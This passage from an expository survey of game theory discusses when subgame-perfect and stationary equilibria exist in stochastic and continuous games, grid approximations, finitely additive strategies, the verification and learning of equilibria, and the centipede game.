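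Barelli and Duggan cover such models with their result on atomless chance moves. The result needs only weak continuity, but payoffs and transitions must be continuous in the state as well. In their example, two agents with capital stocks k₁ and k₂ choose how much to consume, and what they don't consume exactly determines their next capital stocks. Depreciation rates change at random and have a continuous density. The state consists of the two capital stocks and the two depreciation rates, and it is atomless because the latter are random. An SPE therefore exists, although Mertens and Parthasarathy's theorem does not apply. If depreciation is fixed, nothing in the model is random, and Barelli and Duggan obtain an SPE only by adding a public signal between periods. He and Sun also prove existence for continuous stochastic games with atomless transitions.

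### A game in which players need memory

In these theorems, players may use memory, and Levy constructed a game in which they need it. The state contains an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs. One player at a time sees the whole sequence and chooses L or R. One of these actions ends the game, and the other deletes the first sign and passes the move to the next player.

- If the first sign is plus, R ends the game and gives the current player 0.3, while L continues.
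- If the first sign is minus, L ends the game and gives the current player 0.7, while R continues.
- A player who continues gets 1 if the next player chooses L and 0 otherwise.

(These are present values. The game has finitely many players, who take turns, but so many that a player's next turn hardly affects the current decision.)

The best action depends on how likely the next player is to choose L.

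| Probability that the next player chooses L | Best action after plus | Best action after minus |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | R | L |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | L | L |
| Above 0.7 | L | R |

If the next player's action is certain, the current player wants to choose the same action after a plus and the opposite action after a minus.

Suppose a stationary equilibrium exists, and draw the signs by tossing a fair coin. Let m be the probability that the current player randomizes at the sequence drawn. A player who randomizes must be indifferent, so the next player must randomize too. The same remaining sequence can follow a plus or a minus, but the current player can be indifferent in only one of these cases. Deleting the first sign from every sequence at which players randomize therefore gives a set with probability 2m. Players also randomize at every sequence in this set, so 2m is at most m, and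 m must be 0.

Players therefore use pure actions at almost all sequences, and changing any one sign reverses the current player's action. The set of sequences at which the action is L therefore has probability ½. But exchanging two signs changes either no signs or two, so it leaves the action the same. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, a measurable set of random sequences unaffected by such exchanges has probability 0 or 1. This is a contradiction, so no stationary equilibrium exists. Intuitively, the players would need to know whether the number of minus signs ahead is even or odd, but almost every sequence has infinitely many.

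Levy points out that an equilibrium is easy to describe if players can use memory. They can count the minus signs already deleted and choose L if the count is even and R if it is odd. For example, if the count is even and the next sign is a minus, the current player chooses L and gets 0.7. Continuing would make the count odd, so the next player would choose R and the current player would get 0.

The game has perfect information, two actions per player, a compact state space and continuous payoffs. For small ε, it lacks even a stationary ε-equilibrium, and this remains true after small changes to the payoffs, transition probabilities or discount factor. Letting strategies also depend on the period number does not produce an SPE, because players cannot tell from that number how many of the deleted signs were minuses.

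### The corrected second example

Levy's 2013 paper gave a second example in which every possible distribution of the next state has a density relative to one fixed distribution. Economists often make this assumption, and it guarantees a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Levy meant the example to show that an exact stationary equilibrium may still not exist, but Andrew McLennan found a serious error in it. The construction needed a game in which every equilibrium is far from all equilibria of a slightly altered game associated with it. The game in the paper does not have this property, and McLennan proved a theorem implying that no game could meet the conditions Levy set out.

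Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, explain the error and present a new example by Levy that works for every discount factor. The example has eight players and is based on a small game between two of them, A and B. Both get 0 at (Up, Right) and (Down, Left), and 1 otherwise. Their actions also give payoffs to two other players, C and D.

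| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |

(The table lists C's payoff and then D's.)

The equilibria between A and B are (Up, Left), (Up, Middle), (Down, Middle) and (Down, Right), and lotteries between any two that are adjacent on this list. The corresponding payoffs of C and D form three sides of a square. The corners of the square average to (0, 0), but no equilibrium gives C and D those payoffs.

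In the stochastic game, the state is a number t from 0 to 1. After each period, the game either ends or moves to a random point between t and 1. C and D's expected future payoffs affect how other players act, and those players can change A and B's game slightly and so select one of the corners. In a stationary equilibrium, the selected corner would always push C and D's expected future payoffs further from zero as t rises. But these payoffs must be zero at t = 1, where nothing remains to be earned, so they would have to be zero at every t. C and D would then have to get zero at almost every state, which is impossible in the square.

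With a public signal, the players could select each corner with probability ¼, so C and D would always expect zero. They could also use the previous state. If the last state was t, the players can select (1, 1) when the new state falls between t and a cutoff, and (−1, −1) when it falls between the cutoff and 1, with the cutoff chosen to make the average zero. Players with stationary strategies do not use t, so the same payoffs would have to average zero over the interval from t to 1 for every t.

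### Conditions that restore stationarity

According to Barelli and Duggan, Nowak and Raghavan proved in 1992 that a stationary equilibrium exists if transitions are norm-continuous and players can correlate their actions through a public signal. Barelli and Duggan later showed how to replace that signal with memory of the previous period's state and actions, without changing anyone's payoff.

In other results, the signal comes from the state itself. Duggan (2012), in *Noisy Stochastic Games*, proves that a stationary equilibrium exists if the state has a noise component, an atomless part that the previous state and actions do not directly affect. The noise may influence payoffs, as a demand shock does, or serve only as a public signal. In the example with the interval from t to 1, the state is atomless but has no noise component, because the current state determines the range from which Nature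 draws the next one.

A separate result by He and Sun (2017) does not require the state to split into two parts. It assumes that each state also has a coarser description, and that transitions depend only on that description. Roughly speaking, today's play can influence whether tomorrow is warm or cold but not the later decimals of the temperature, which can again serve as a signal.

### Long-run averages

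When players care only about their long-run average payoff, continuity at infinity fails, and stationary strategies may not be enough even with finitely many states. An example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Each day, player 2 writes down 0 or 1 and player 1 guesses which. Player 1 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and player 2 wants to keep player 1's payoff low. The game continues after a guess of 0, but the first time player 1 guesses 1, that day's payoff repeats forever.

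Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of ½ by tossing a coin every day. With a discount factor δ, player 1 can guarantee ½ by guessing 1 with probability

(1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

each day. This is 1/11 for δ = 0.9 and 1/101 for δ = 0.99. As player 1 becomes more patient, the strategy approaches never guessing 1, and player 2 can defeat that by always writing 1. If player 1 instead guesses 1 with some fixed positive probability, player 2 can always write 0, so that player 1 eventually guesses wrong and gets 0 forever. With long-run averages, every stationary strategy of player 1 therefore guarantees nothing. To get close to ½, player 1 must keep track of what player 2 has written and be readier to guess 1 when player 2 has written many 1s.

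For such games, theorists look for a uniform ε-equilibrium, a single profile that is an ε-Nash equilibrium in every sufficiently long finite version of the game and gives nearly the same average payoffs in all of them. Neyman shows that one profile can also be an approximate equilibrium for a range of similar time preferences, which helps when we know players' patience only roughly. The following classes of games with finitely many states and actions have a uniform ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

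| Class of games | Proved by |
|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum games | Mertens and Neyman, 1981 |
| Perfect information | Thuijsman and Raghavan, 1997 |
| Three-player absorbing games | Solan, 1999 |
| All two-player games | Vieille, 2000 |

An absorbing game has one state in which play can continue, and once play leaves it, the payoffs are fixed.

These theorems concern Nash equilibria, and their proofs often rely on threats that the punishers might not want to carry out. Two-player zero-sum games have a stronger result. In *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, Flesch and Solan (2023) prove that each player has a strategy that guarantees nearly the best possible security level in every subgame. In a two-player zero-sum game, two such strategies, one for each player, form an ε-SPE.

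Nobody knows whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform ε-equilibrium. Neyman calls this a foundational open problem in a paper dated July 2026. Flesch and Solan prove that some subgame always has an ε-Nash equilibrium, even when the game has countably many states and the payoffs are arbitrary bounded Borel functions. Such games need not have an ε-SPE, as the game in which Alice and Bob pass the move back and forth shows.

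### Three players who may quit

Quitting games are among the simplest absorbing games. In each period, every player either continues or quits, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. The payoffs depend on who quits but not on when. János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze published a three-player example in 1997.

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
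| Player 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No stationary equilibrium exists. If nobody ever quit, any player could gain by quitting. If only player 1 might quit, player 3 would get 0 but could get 1 by quitting. If only players 1 and 2 might quit, player 2 would rather wait and get 3. The other cases with one or two possible quitters follow by symmetry. If all three might quit, comparing player 1's payoffs from quitting and from never quitting shows that player 1 is willing to quit only if player 2 is more likely to quit than player 3. By symmetry, player 3 must also be more likely to quit than player 1, and player 1 more likely than player 2, but these three conditions cannot all hold.

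The players can instead take turns. Player 1 quits with probability ½ in the first period, player 2 does so in the second and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle repeats. At player 1's turn, the expected payoffs are (1, 2, 1). Player 1 gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 from continuing. Player 3 also expects 1 whether she quits or continues, while player 2 expects 2 from continuing and only ½ from quitting. No deviation raises anyone's payoff, so this is an exact SPE, but the players must keep track of whose turn it is.

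Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2026), in *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games*, study patterns like this, in which exactly one player randomizes at any moment. They characterize a subset of the ε-SPE payoffs of quitting games, but do not prove that every quitting game has an ε-SPE.

### Recent existence results

In *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, Solan and Vieille (2025) study absorbing games with any number of players in which everyone gets 0 until the game is absorbed and a positive payoff afterwards. For example, suppose that such a game can end only if two players press their buttons in the same period. Three of the four combinations of their actions let the game continue, and in a two-by-two table these form an L shape rather than a rectangle.

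More generally, we can group the combinations that let the game continue by linking any two that differ in only one player's action. Solan and Vieille prove that an ε-Nash equilibrium exists for every ε > 0 if none of these groups is a rectangle, which is the set of all combinations of some set of actions for each player. The proof joins near-equilibria of many finite games, each using the expected payoffs of the next as its final payoffs. It does not give an ε-SPE, because its threats need not be credible. The theorem also excludes quitting games, because they continue only if everyone continues, and that single combination is a rectangle.

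Public signals also make existence easier to establish here. Earlier work showed that every quitting game has an ε-Nash equilibrium if the players see a public signal in each period. Munk and Solan extend this result to two classes of absorbing games in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*. In a companion paper, Solan and Vieille use a public correlation device to cover all positive recursive stochastic games, including those with several non-absorbing states.

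*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, November 2026) shows that public information already present in a game can replace these signals. In the stopping games it studies, payoffs may change over time and depend on random events that all players observe. The paper proves that an ε-Nash equilibrium exists for any number of players if, at every stage, the information still to come is rich enough to generate a uniformly distributed random number.

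One fair coin toss per period is enough, because the players can wait for a block of tosses and use it as an approximate public signal, even though a single toss is not atomless. The condition fails if heads becomes rare too quickly. For example, if the probability of heads starts at ½ and halves each period, there is a 29 percent chance that heads never appears.

For three players, Simon and colleagues prove that an ε-Nash equilibrium exists without any condition on the information, using periodic play like the cycle above. They do not know whether the result extends to four or more players. Both theorems concern ε-Nash equilibria, so neither shows that an ε-SPE exists.

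## Finite grids and near-equilibria as approximations

A computer program that solves a game with continuous choices usually replaces each interval with a finite grid, such as the multiples of 0.01. The grid game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) because it has finitely many actions. If the horizon is finite, Selten's procedure can find one. If it is infinite, the program must also cut the game off at some stage. But the original game may not have an SPE.

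Even if the real choices are discrete, there may be no obvious grid to use. Hellwig and Leininger (1986), in *A Note on the Relation between Discrete and Continuous Games*, therefore ask that results not depend much on the grid. One-stage games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs meet this requirement because, as the grid gets finer, some subsequence of the Nash equilibria converges to a Nash equilibrium of the continuous game. With more stages, a strategy is a function of the history, and such functions may not converge.

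### When players move one at a time

In the earlier two-player example, player 1 gets the chosen number *a* if player 2 responds with L and 0 otherwise, and player 2 prefers L when *a* is below 0.5 and R when it is above. If player 1 can choose only multiples of 0.1, there is an SPE whichever way player 2 breaks the tie at 0.5. If player 2 breaks it with L, player 1 chooses 0.5. If player 2 breaks it with R, player 1 chooses 0.4, the largest grid point below 0.5. In the continuous game, only breaking the tie with L gives an SPE.

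Under the second rule, as with the near-equilibria earlier, the paths converge to the equilibrium path (½, L) as the grid gets finer, but the limit of the strategies is not an equilibrium.

In other games, the strategies do not converge. Suppose player 2 always gets 0, the grid consists of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and player 2 responds with L to even multiples of 1/n and with R to odd ones. For n = 2, 4, 6 and 8, the responses to ½ are R, L, R and L. The path still converges to (1, L), because player 1 chooses the highest even multiple, which is 1 or 1 − 1/n, and player 2 responds with L.

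A path contains one action per stage, and each action comes from a compact set, so every sequence of paths has a convergent subsequence. But a strategy in a continuous game specifies an action at uncountably many histories, so a sequence of strategies may have no subsequence that converges at every history.

Hellwig and Leininger proved that in finite-horizon games with perfect information and no chance moves, every limit of grid equilibrium paths is an equilibrium path of the continuous game. *Subgame perfect equilibrium in continuous games of perfect information* (Hellwig, Leininger and colleagues, 1990) bases its existence proof on the same kind of approximation. Harris explains the convergence result by adding a dummy player who moves first and chooses a grid number n or "infinity". The other players must use the nth grid if the dummy chooses n, and they play the original game if the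 dummy chooses infinity. The enlarged game satisfies the assumptions of Harris's 1985 theorem, so its equilibrium paths vary upper hemicontinuously with the dummy's choice. The limit of the grid paths is therefore an equilibrium path after "infinity", and so of the original game.

We still need strategies that support the limit path. Carmona describes a construction, due to Börgers and to Hellwig and colleagues, that starts from a sequence of ever closer near-equilibria. We first choose a subsequence along which the path from the start converges. For each possible first move, we then choose a further subsequence, which may differ between moves, along which the path after that move converges, and we continue in this way. To check a deviation, we only have to compare the paths with and without it, and both converge along the same subsequence. Any gain from deviating shrinks to zero along the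 sequence, so there is no gain in the limit.

Carmona applies this method to a race in which two players take turns bidding. Higher bids bring a player closer to the finishing line, and the first to reach it wins a prize. Payoffs jump at the line, so Harris's theorem does not apply. But if a player wins in some period on the limit path, that player would not keep falling just short of the line in that period along the near-equilibria, because a slightly higher bid would win the prize sooner. Payoffs therefore converge along these paths, and the race has an SPE.

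In games with chance moves, a finite grid can fail to approximate the continuous game. Suppose players 1 and 2 in Luttmer and Mariotti's game may choose only multiples of h. If player 3 would stop after both choose 1, player 1 chooses 1 − h, player 2 chooses 1, and their payoffs are 3(1 − h)/2 and 3/2. As h goes to 0, the payoffs converge to (3/2, 3/2), which players 1 and 2 cannot get in the original game when both choose 1. The payoffs jump in the same way in He and Sun's family of games as the noise disappears.

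### The greyhound game on a grid

Suppose the bettors in the greyhound game are now limited to multiples of h, the other players' choices are unchanged, and both referees name C after a tie. If bettor A contributes nothing, bettor B has the following options.

| B's contribution | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| h | −h |
| 2h | −2h |

B therefore contributes h. Given this, A gets 0 by contributing nothing and less by contributing anything. This is an SPE of the grid game, with payoffs 0 and −h for the bettors.

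If the referees instead each toss a separate coin after a tie, there is an equilibrium in which each bettor contributes h with probability 1 − 2h and nothing otherwise. But in every SPE the bettors' payoffs lie between −h and h, because each bettor can guarantee at least −h by contributing h, and their payoffs never sum to more than 0.

As h shrinks, the outcome converges to a tie decided by a shared fair coin, which no strategies of the original game can produce without a public signal.

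### Near-equilibria of the continuous game

The grid strategies also form an h-SPE of the continuous game. They are the near-equilibrium described earlier, with the bettors' roles swapped. The continuous game therefore has an ε-SPE for every positive ε, although it has no SPE.

A rounding argument extends this to every game with continuous payoffs, compact action sets that do not depend on earlier moves, and no chance moves. We first solve the game on a grid. In the continuous game, the players then treat each past move as the nearest grid point and respond as in the grid solution. If rounding every move changes each payoff by at most ε/2, no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

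For example, suppose a game has ten continuous choices, and moving one of them by a distance d changes any payoff by at most d. On a grid with spacing 0.001, rounding moves each choice by at most 0.0005 and so changes a payoff by at most 0.005. The grid solution then gives a 0.01-SPE. (Harris wrote in 1990 that he believed a more general existence claim by Chakrabarti from 1988 but could not vouch for its proof.)

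Harris shows that every limit of grid equilibrium paths is an equilibrium path of the game with public signals. The proof treats the grid number as a parameter, as with the dummy player, and uses the fact that equilibrium paths with public signals vary upper hemicontinuously.

For limits of ε-SPE paths, he replaces each player with a separate agent in each period, who must come within ε of their best payoff. When ε is zero, this version has the same equilibrium paths as the original game, by the one-shot deviation principle.

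Public signals also allow outcomes that are not limits of this kind. In the concert stage of Osborne's example, a coin toss can give the players expected payoffs of (2, 2). But this stage has only finitely many actions, so limits of its near-equilibria are ordinary equilibria, none of which gives (2, 2).

### Grabbing a dollar and adopting a technology

The limit of a grid can also involve a hidden coin when players choose when to act in continuous time. In one version of the grab-the-dollar game, two players each choose in every period whether to grab the dollar or wait. A player who grabs it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0, but if both grab at once, each loses 1. In a symmetric equilibrium, each grabs with probability ½ in every period. The chance that nobody has grabbed after ten periods is about one in a million, so if the periods are very short, the game ends almost immediately. The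 three possible outcomes, in which the first player grabs alone, the second grabs alone, or both grab together, then each have probability ⅓.

In continuous time, players who randomize independently at the first instant cannot produce these probabilities. Someone is certain to grab only if at least one player grabs with certainty, but then the other player cannot grab alone.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study two firms that can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, writes L, F and M for a firm's payoffs from adopting first, second and at the same time as the other. At first it is better to be second, but from some date T₁ it is better to be first. Each firm then wants to adopt just before the other, which moves adoption earlier, to T₁. In continuous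 time, no ordinary lottery over dates supports this outcome. A firm adopts at T₁ only if the other would adopt immediately after T₁, which would require an infinite rate of adoption.

Fudenberg and Tirole therefore let firms randomize repeatedly within a single instant. Steg shows that this is a limit of grid equilibria. There is a unique symmetric SPE on every time grid, and after T₁ the probability that a firm adopts in a given period converges to

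α = (L − F)/(L − M).

Suppose both players repeat a lottery, each acting with probability α, until somebody acts. They then act together with probability α/(2 − α). In the dollar game α is ½, as before, so this probability is ⅓. At T₁, L equals F, so α is zero, and in the limit exactly one firm adopts, with each firm equally likely to do so.

Harris points out that Fudenberg and Tirole's games have other equilibria that need no correlation, so the games are not counterexamples to existence. In the dollar game, for example, there is an equilibrium in which one player always grabs and the other never grabs. Steg also finds time-grid equilibria in which the firms take turns to adopt. Whether the outcomes of these equilibria converge depends strongly on the grids and on which firm starts.

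A game on a time grid can also lack equilibria that the continuous-time game has. If adopting together at a late date is profitable enough, the firms can coordinate on that date in continuous time. On a grid, each firm would gain by adopting one period before the other, so the plan unravels like cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The gain from a one-period lead shrinks with the length of the period, so late joint adoption is still a limit of near-equilibria.

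### Choosing a number just above zero

Bettor B wants to contribute the smallest positive amount, but no such amount exists. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, solve this kind of problem by allowing finitely additive mixed strategies, a more general kind of lottery. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in these strategies, with any number of players and actions and even if payoffs are discontinuous.

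Ordinary probability is countably additive, which means the probabilities of an infinite list of separate events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. This rules out a uniform choice among all positive integers, because their probabilities must add up to one. The sum would be infinite if every integer had the same positive probability, and zero if every integer had probability zero.

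Finite additivity requires probabilities to add up only for finitely many disjoint events. Every integer can then have probability zero, while the even numbers have probability ½ and the multiples of ten have probability 1/10. We can construct such a lottery by drawing uniformly from the numbers 1 to N and letting N grow. Some shares never converge. For example, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 oscillates between about 1/9 and 5/9. We can still assign a limiting probability to every set in a consistent way, but the existence proof gives no formula for the assignment.

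A similar lottery can put probability 1 on the interval (0, ε] for every ε > 0. If B uses it while A contributes nothing, and the referees would name C after a tie, B's expected payoff is 0. Any particular contribution would give B less, so the bettors' stage has an exact equilibrium.

To prove the general theorem, Khan and colleagues take larger and larger finite sets of actions. Each finite game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and these equilibria have limits because finitely additive lotteries form a compact set. Any deviation is eventually available in the finite games, where it is not profitable, so it is not profitable in the limit. Earlier results were narrower. According to *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012), Marinacci proved existence in 1997 under purely measure-theoretic conditions, but Khan and colleagues point out that the games he covered are equivalent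 to games with compact action sets and continuous payoffs.

A drawback of the theorem is that the players' lotteries may not determine their payoffs. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the one with the lower number pays the other 1. If both choose uniformly from all whole numbers, any particular number loses with probability 1, so neither player gains by switching to one. But these lotteries do not determine how likely each player is to win, because whatever number player 2 names, player 1's is higher with probability 1, and vice versa. Khan and colleagues therefore add a joint probability to the description of the equilibrium, and player 1's payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. If we allow only limits of equilibria of finite games, the payoff must be −1, 0 or 1, depending on which player, if either, can name larger numbers in those games.

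Their definition also rules out only gains from switching to a particular action. With ordinary lotteries, that is enough to rule out gains from switching to another lottery, but here it is not. Khan and colleagues reply that a switch to another lottery is not well defined until we specify the limit that produces it.

The theorem treats a strategy as a single choice made at the start, so the equilibrium may rest on an empty threat and need not be subgame perfect. Khan and colleagues leave games with several stages to future work. One difficulty is that putting a grid on the actions at each stage can give a substantively different game from choosing a finite set of complete strategies.

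### What a grid solution establishes

A solution on one grid is an SPE of the grid game and, under the conditions of the rounding argument, gives a near-equilibrium of the continuous game. Even if the solutions converge as the grid gets finer, they do not prove that the continuous game has an exact SPE. In the greyhound game, for example, the bettors' payoffs converge to zero, but the continuous game has no SPE. One warning sign in the grid solution is that the referees rely on tiny differences in finishing times to agree. If later players coordinate on differences that vanish as the grid gets finer, the limit may need a public signal.

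A grid can also miss an SPE when players move one at a time. Suppose player 1 chooses a number *a* from 0 to 1, and then player 2 picks L or R. Player 1 gets 0 from L and 1 from R, while player 2 gets 0 from L and −(*a* − ½)² from R. In one SPE, player 1 chooses ½ and player 2 responds with R. A grid that divides the interval into an odd number of equal steps does not contain ½, so player 2 always responds with L and this SPE does not appear. A search for near-equilibria would find it, since R gives player 2 almost the same payoff as L when *a* is close to ½.

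If payoffs are discontinuous, the details of the grid can matter however fine it is. Khan and colleagues discuss a 1957 game by Sion and Wolfe in which two players each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and player 2 already has half a unit on the second. Player 1's equilibrium payoff is 0.4 if both players use the same grid, but ⅓ if player 2 can get slightly closer to ½ from below. Khan and colleagues conclude that a continuous game is not fully specified until we know which large finite sets it represents.

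Sometimes the finite set is known. If bets must be in whole cents, the greyhound game with a one-cent grid is the actual game, and it has an SPE. One bettor can pay a cent for a race, and the referees do not need a coin.

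## From the existence of an equilibrium to the play of agents

With a one-cent grid, the greyhound game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), but we cannot infer from this alone how anyone will bet. A game can have several SPEs with different outcomes. Agents may be unable to find any of them, rational agents may have no good reason to follow one, and real agents may do something else.

### Many equilibria

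In a finite game without chance moves where players move one at a time, backward induction leads to exactly one SPE if no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes. Ties can allow more than one SPE. In the greyhound game with whole cents, for example, which bettor pays for a race depends on how the referees would settle a tie, and the rules favor neither bettor.

Repetition creates far more equilibria. Suppose two players repeat this prisoner's dilemma forever, with a discount factor of 0.9:

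| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under an equal plan, both players use the trigger strategies described earlier and cooperate in every round. Under an uneven plan, both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. If either departs from this plan, both again defect forever. The discounted average payoffs are (3, 3) under the equal plan and about (3.95, 1.58) under the uneven one.

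Both plans are SPEs. Under the uneven plan, we mainly need to check player 2. In an odd round, player 2 expects 1.58 from keeping to the plan and 1.4 from defecting, which gives 5 once and 1 from then on. In an even round, player 2 expects 1.42 from keeping to the plan and 1 from defecting. Player 2 therefore does better by keeping to the plan, even though it means being exploited every other round.

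The folk theorem generalizes this. A player's floor is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player in the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that. If players are patient enough, an SPE can give them any combination of average payoffs that the stage game can produce and that leaves everyone above their floor. With more than two players, the theorem also requires enough variety in the possible payoffs to reward those who carry out a punishment. The economist Franklin Fisher pointed out that in markets with a few large firms, costs and demand alone therefore do not determine what the firms will do.

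Players who choose different equilibria can all end up worse off. Suppose player 1 follows the uneven plan and player 2 the equal one. Both cooperate in round 1, and player 1 defects in round 2 as planned. Player 2 treats this as a violation and defects in round 3. Player 1 treats that as a violation, and both defect forever from round 4. Their strategies do not form an equilibrium together, although each is part of one. The players average about 1.48 and 1.43, less than either would get if both followed the same plan.

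### Finding and checking an equilibrium

When players move one at a time, backward induction examines each option at each history once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the game tree. But the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With two options per move, a game of 10 moves has 1,024 complete histories, and a game of 50 moves has about a million billion. When players move simultaneously, each history requires computing a Nash equilibrium instead of simply comparing one player's options.

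If the future depends only on the current state, we can solve the game once for each state and number of remaining periods. With 1,000 states and a million periods, this takes a billion steps. That is feasible, but each digit added to the number of periods multiplies the work by ten.

Finding an equilibrium may take too much computation, so Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study how much computation is needed to check a proposed one. In their games, each agent wants to reach one of its goal states before a fixed deadline, and chance affects how the state changes. The proposed strategies are small programs that read the history and output a probability distribution over actions.

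Checking an SPE takes memory polynomial in the size of the description of the game and the strategies, which puts the problem in the class PSPACE. It may still take exponential time, as backward induction does in these games. Checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. So unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, checking an SPE is easier than checking a Nash equilibrium, even though SPE is the stronger concept.

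By the one-deviation property, an algorithm needs to find only one profitable change at one history to reject a proposed SPE. Rajasekaran and Vardi show that it can search for one without storing the whole game. When a profile is not a Nash equilibrium, a player might gain only through a long series of changes, each useless by itself. A single bad action also doesn't rule out a Nash equilibrium if play never reaches it. To check for a Nash equilibrium, the algorithm therefore has to work out the best complete deviation from the start of the game.

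Agents may also have to learn a game whose rules they do not know. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) train agents by trial and error to achieve goals that unfold over time, such as reaching a target without ever colliding. Each agent also has a requirement, such as succeeding at least 80 percent of the time.

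These games have finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon, so a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. But possibly none of a game's equilibria meets a given agent's requirement. In the guessing game that Slantchev took from Fudenberg and Tirole, each player wins with probability ½ in the only equilibrium. However long it trains, an agent that must win 80 percent of the time cannot meet that requirement in equilibrium.

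Nash-Q, one of the learning methods, estimates the payoffs of every stage game and repeatedly solves those games for a Nash equilibrium. If a stage game has several equilibria, a small error in the estimates can change which one the method selects, and so change the estimated value of every earlier stage. Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q converges if small errors in the estimates lead to only small errors in the selected payoffs and some standard conditions on learning hold. In their experiments, Nash-Q finished only on a small matrix game and ran out of time after 96 hours on everything else.

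Other methods did finish, and in the experiments, gains of up to 0.05 counted as negligible. In an apple-harvesting task, one agent succeeded 82 percent of the time, just above its required 80 percent. But a search for deviations found possible gains totaling 0.21 across the agents, so the group was not close to an equilibrium.

### Do rational players have to follow backward induction?

Even in a game with a single SPE that everyone can calculate, players may have reasons not to follow it. The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass, and the total payoff doubles with every pass. The dollar amounts below come from a version that several experiments used.

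| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | |
| Player 1 gets | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 64 | 32 | 256 |
| Player 2 gets | 1 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 128 | 64 |

At turn 6, player 2 prefers 128 to 64 and stops. Player 1 therefore stops at turn 5 to get 64 instead of 32, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to turn 1. In the only SPE, both players stop at every turn, so the game ends at once with payoffs of 4 and 1.

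Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information without ties. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), he explains that the theorem relies on a strong notion he calls substantive rationality, which requires players to be ready to act rationally at every history, including those they know play will never reach.

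Critics asked what player 2 should think if player 1 passes at turn 1. Player 2 was certain that this would not happen, so at least one of the assumptions behind that certainty must be false. Player 2 might conclude that player 1 tends to pass and may pass again. Stopping now gives player 2 a payoff of 8. Passing now and planning to stop at turn 4 gives 32 if player 1 passes again and 4 if player 1 stops, so passing is better if the probability that player 1 passes again is above 1/7. Player 1 can do a similar calculation at turn 1, so passing at that turn may be rational after all.

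Ken Binmore made the centipede game central to his 1996 critique of the theorem. Philip Reny argued in 1992 that even if players start with a shared belief in each other's rationality, they cannot keep it after a first pass, so later play need not follow backward induction.

Aumann rejects this argument, but his 1998 paper also shows that the result for the centipede game does not depend on it. The game ends at turn 1 if it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at every turn that play actually reaches. This proof requires no assumption about what anyone would believe after a surprising move. Suppose turn 3 were the last turn that play could reach. If play got there, player 2 must have passed at turn 2 knowing that the game would end at turn 3. But that gives player 2 only 4, and stopping would have given 8, so player 2 chose irrationally at a turn that play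 reached. The same contradiction rules out every other turn after the first.

This weaker assumption is not enough in all games of perfect information. Both of Aumann's theorems also define knowledge as absolute certainty. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (Broome and Rabinowicz, 1999) likewise defends the conclusion that the game ends at the first move. These defenses show what follows from common knowledge, but they don't explain why players would have it. With the payoffs above, player 1 gains by passing if the probability that player 2 will pass at turn 2 is above 1/7. A player who is only 80 percent sure that the opponent will stop should therefore pass, and is just as rational as one who is certain and stops.

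### How people play the centipede game

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey had pairs of people take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pile of money or pass. Only about 5 percent took it on the first turn. According to Caltech, where they ran the study, just one of 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity. People became more likely to take it as the game went on, but nine still passed on the fourth and last turn.

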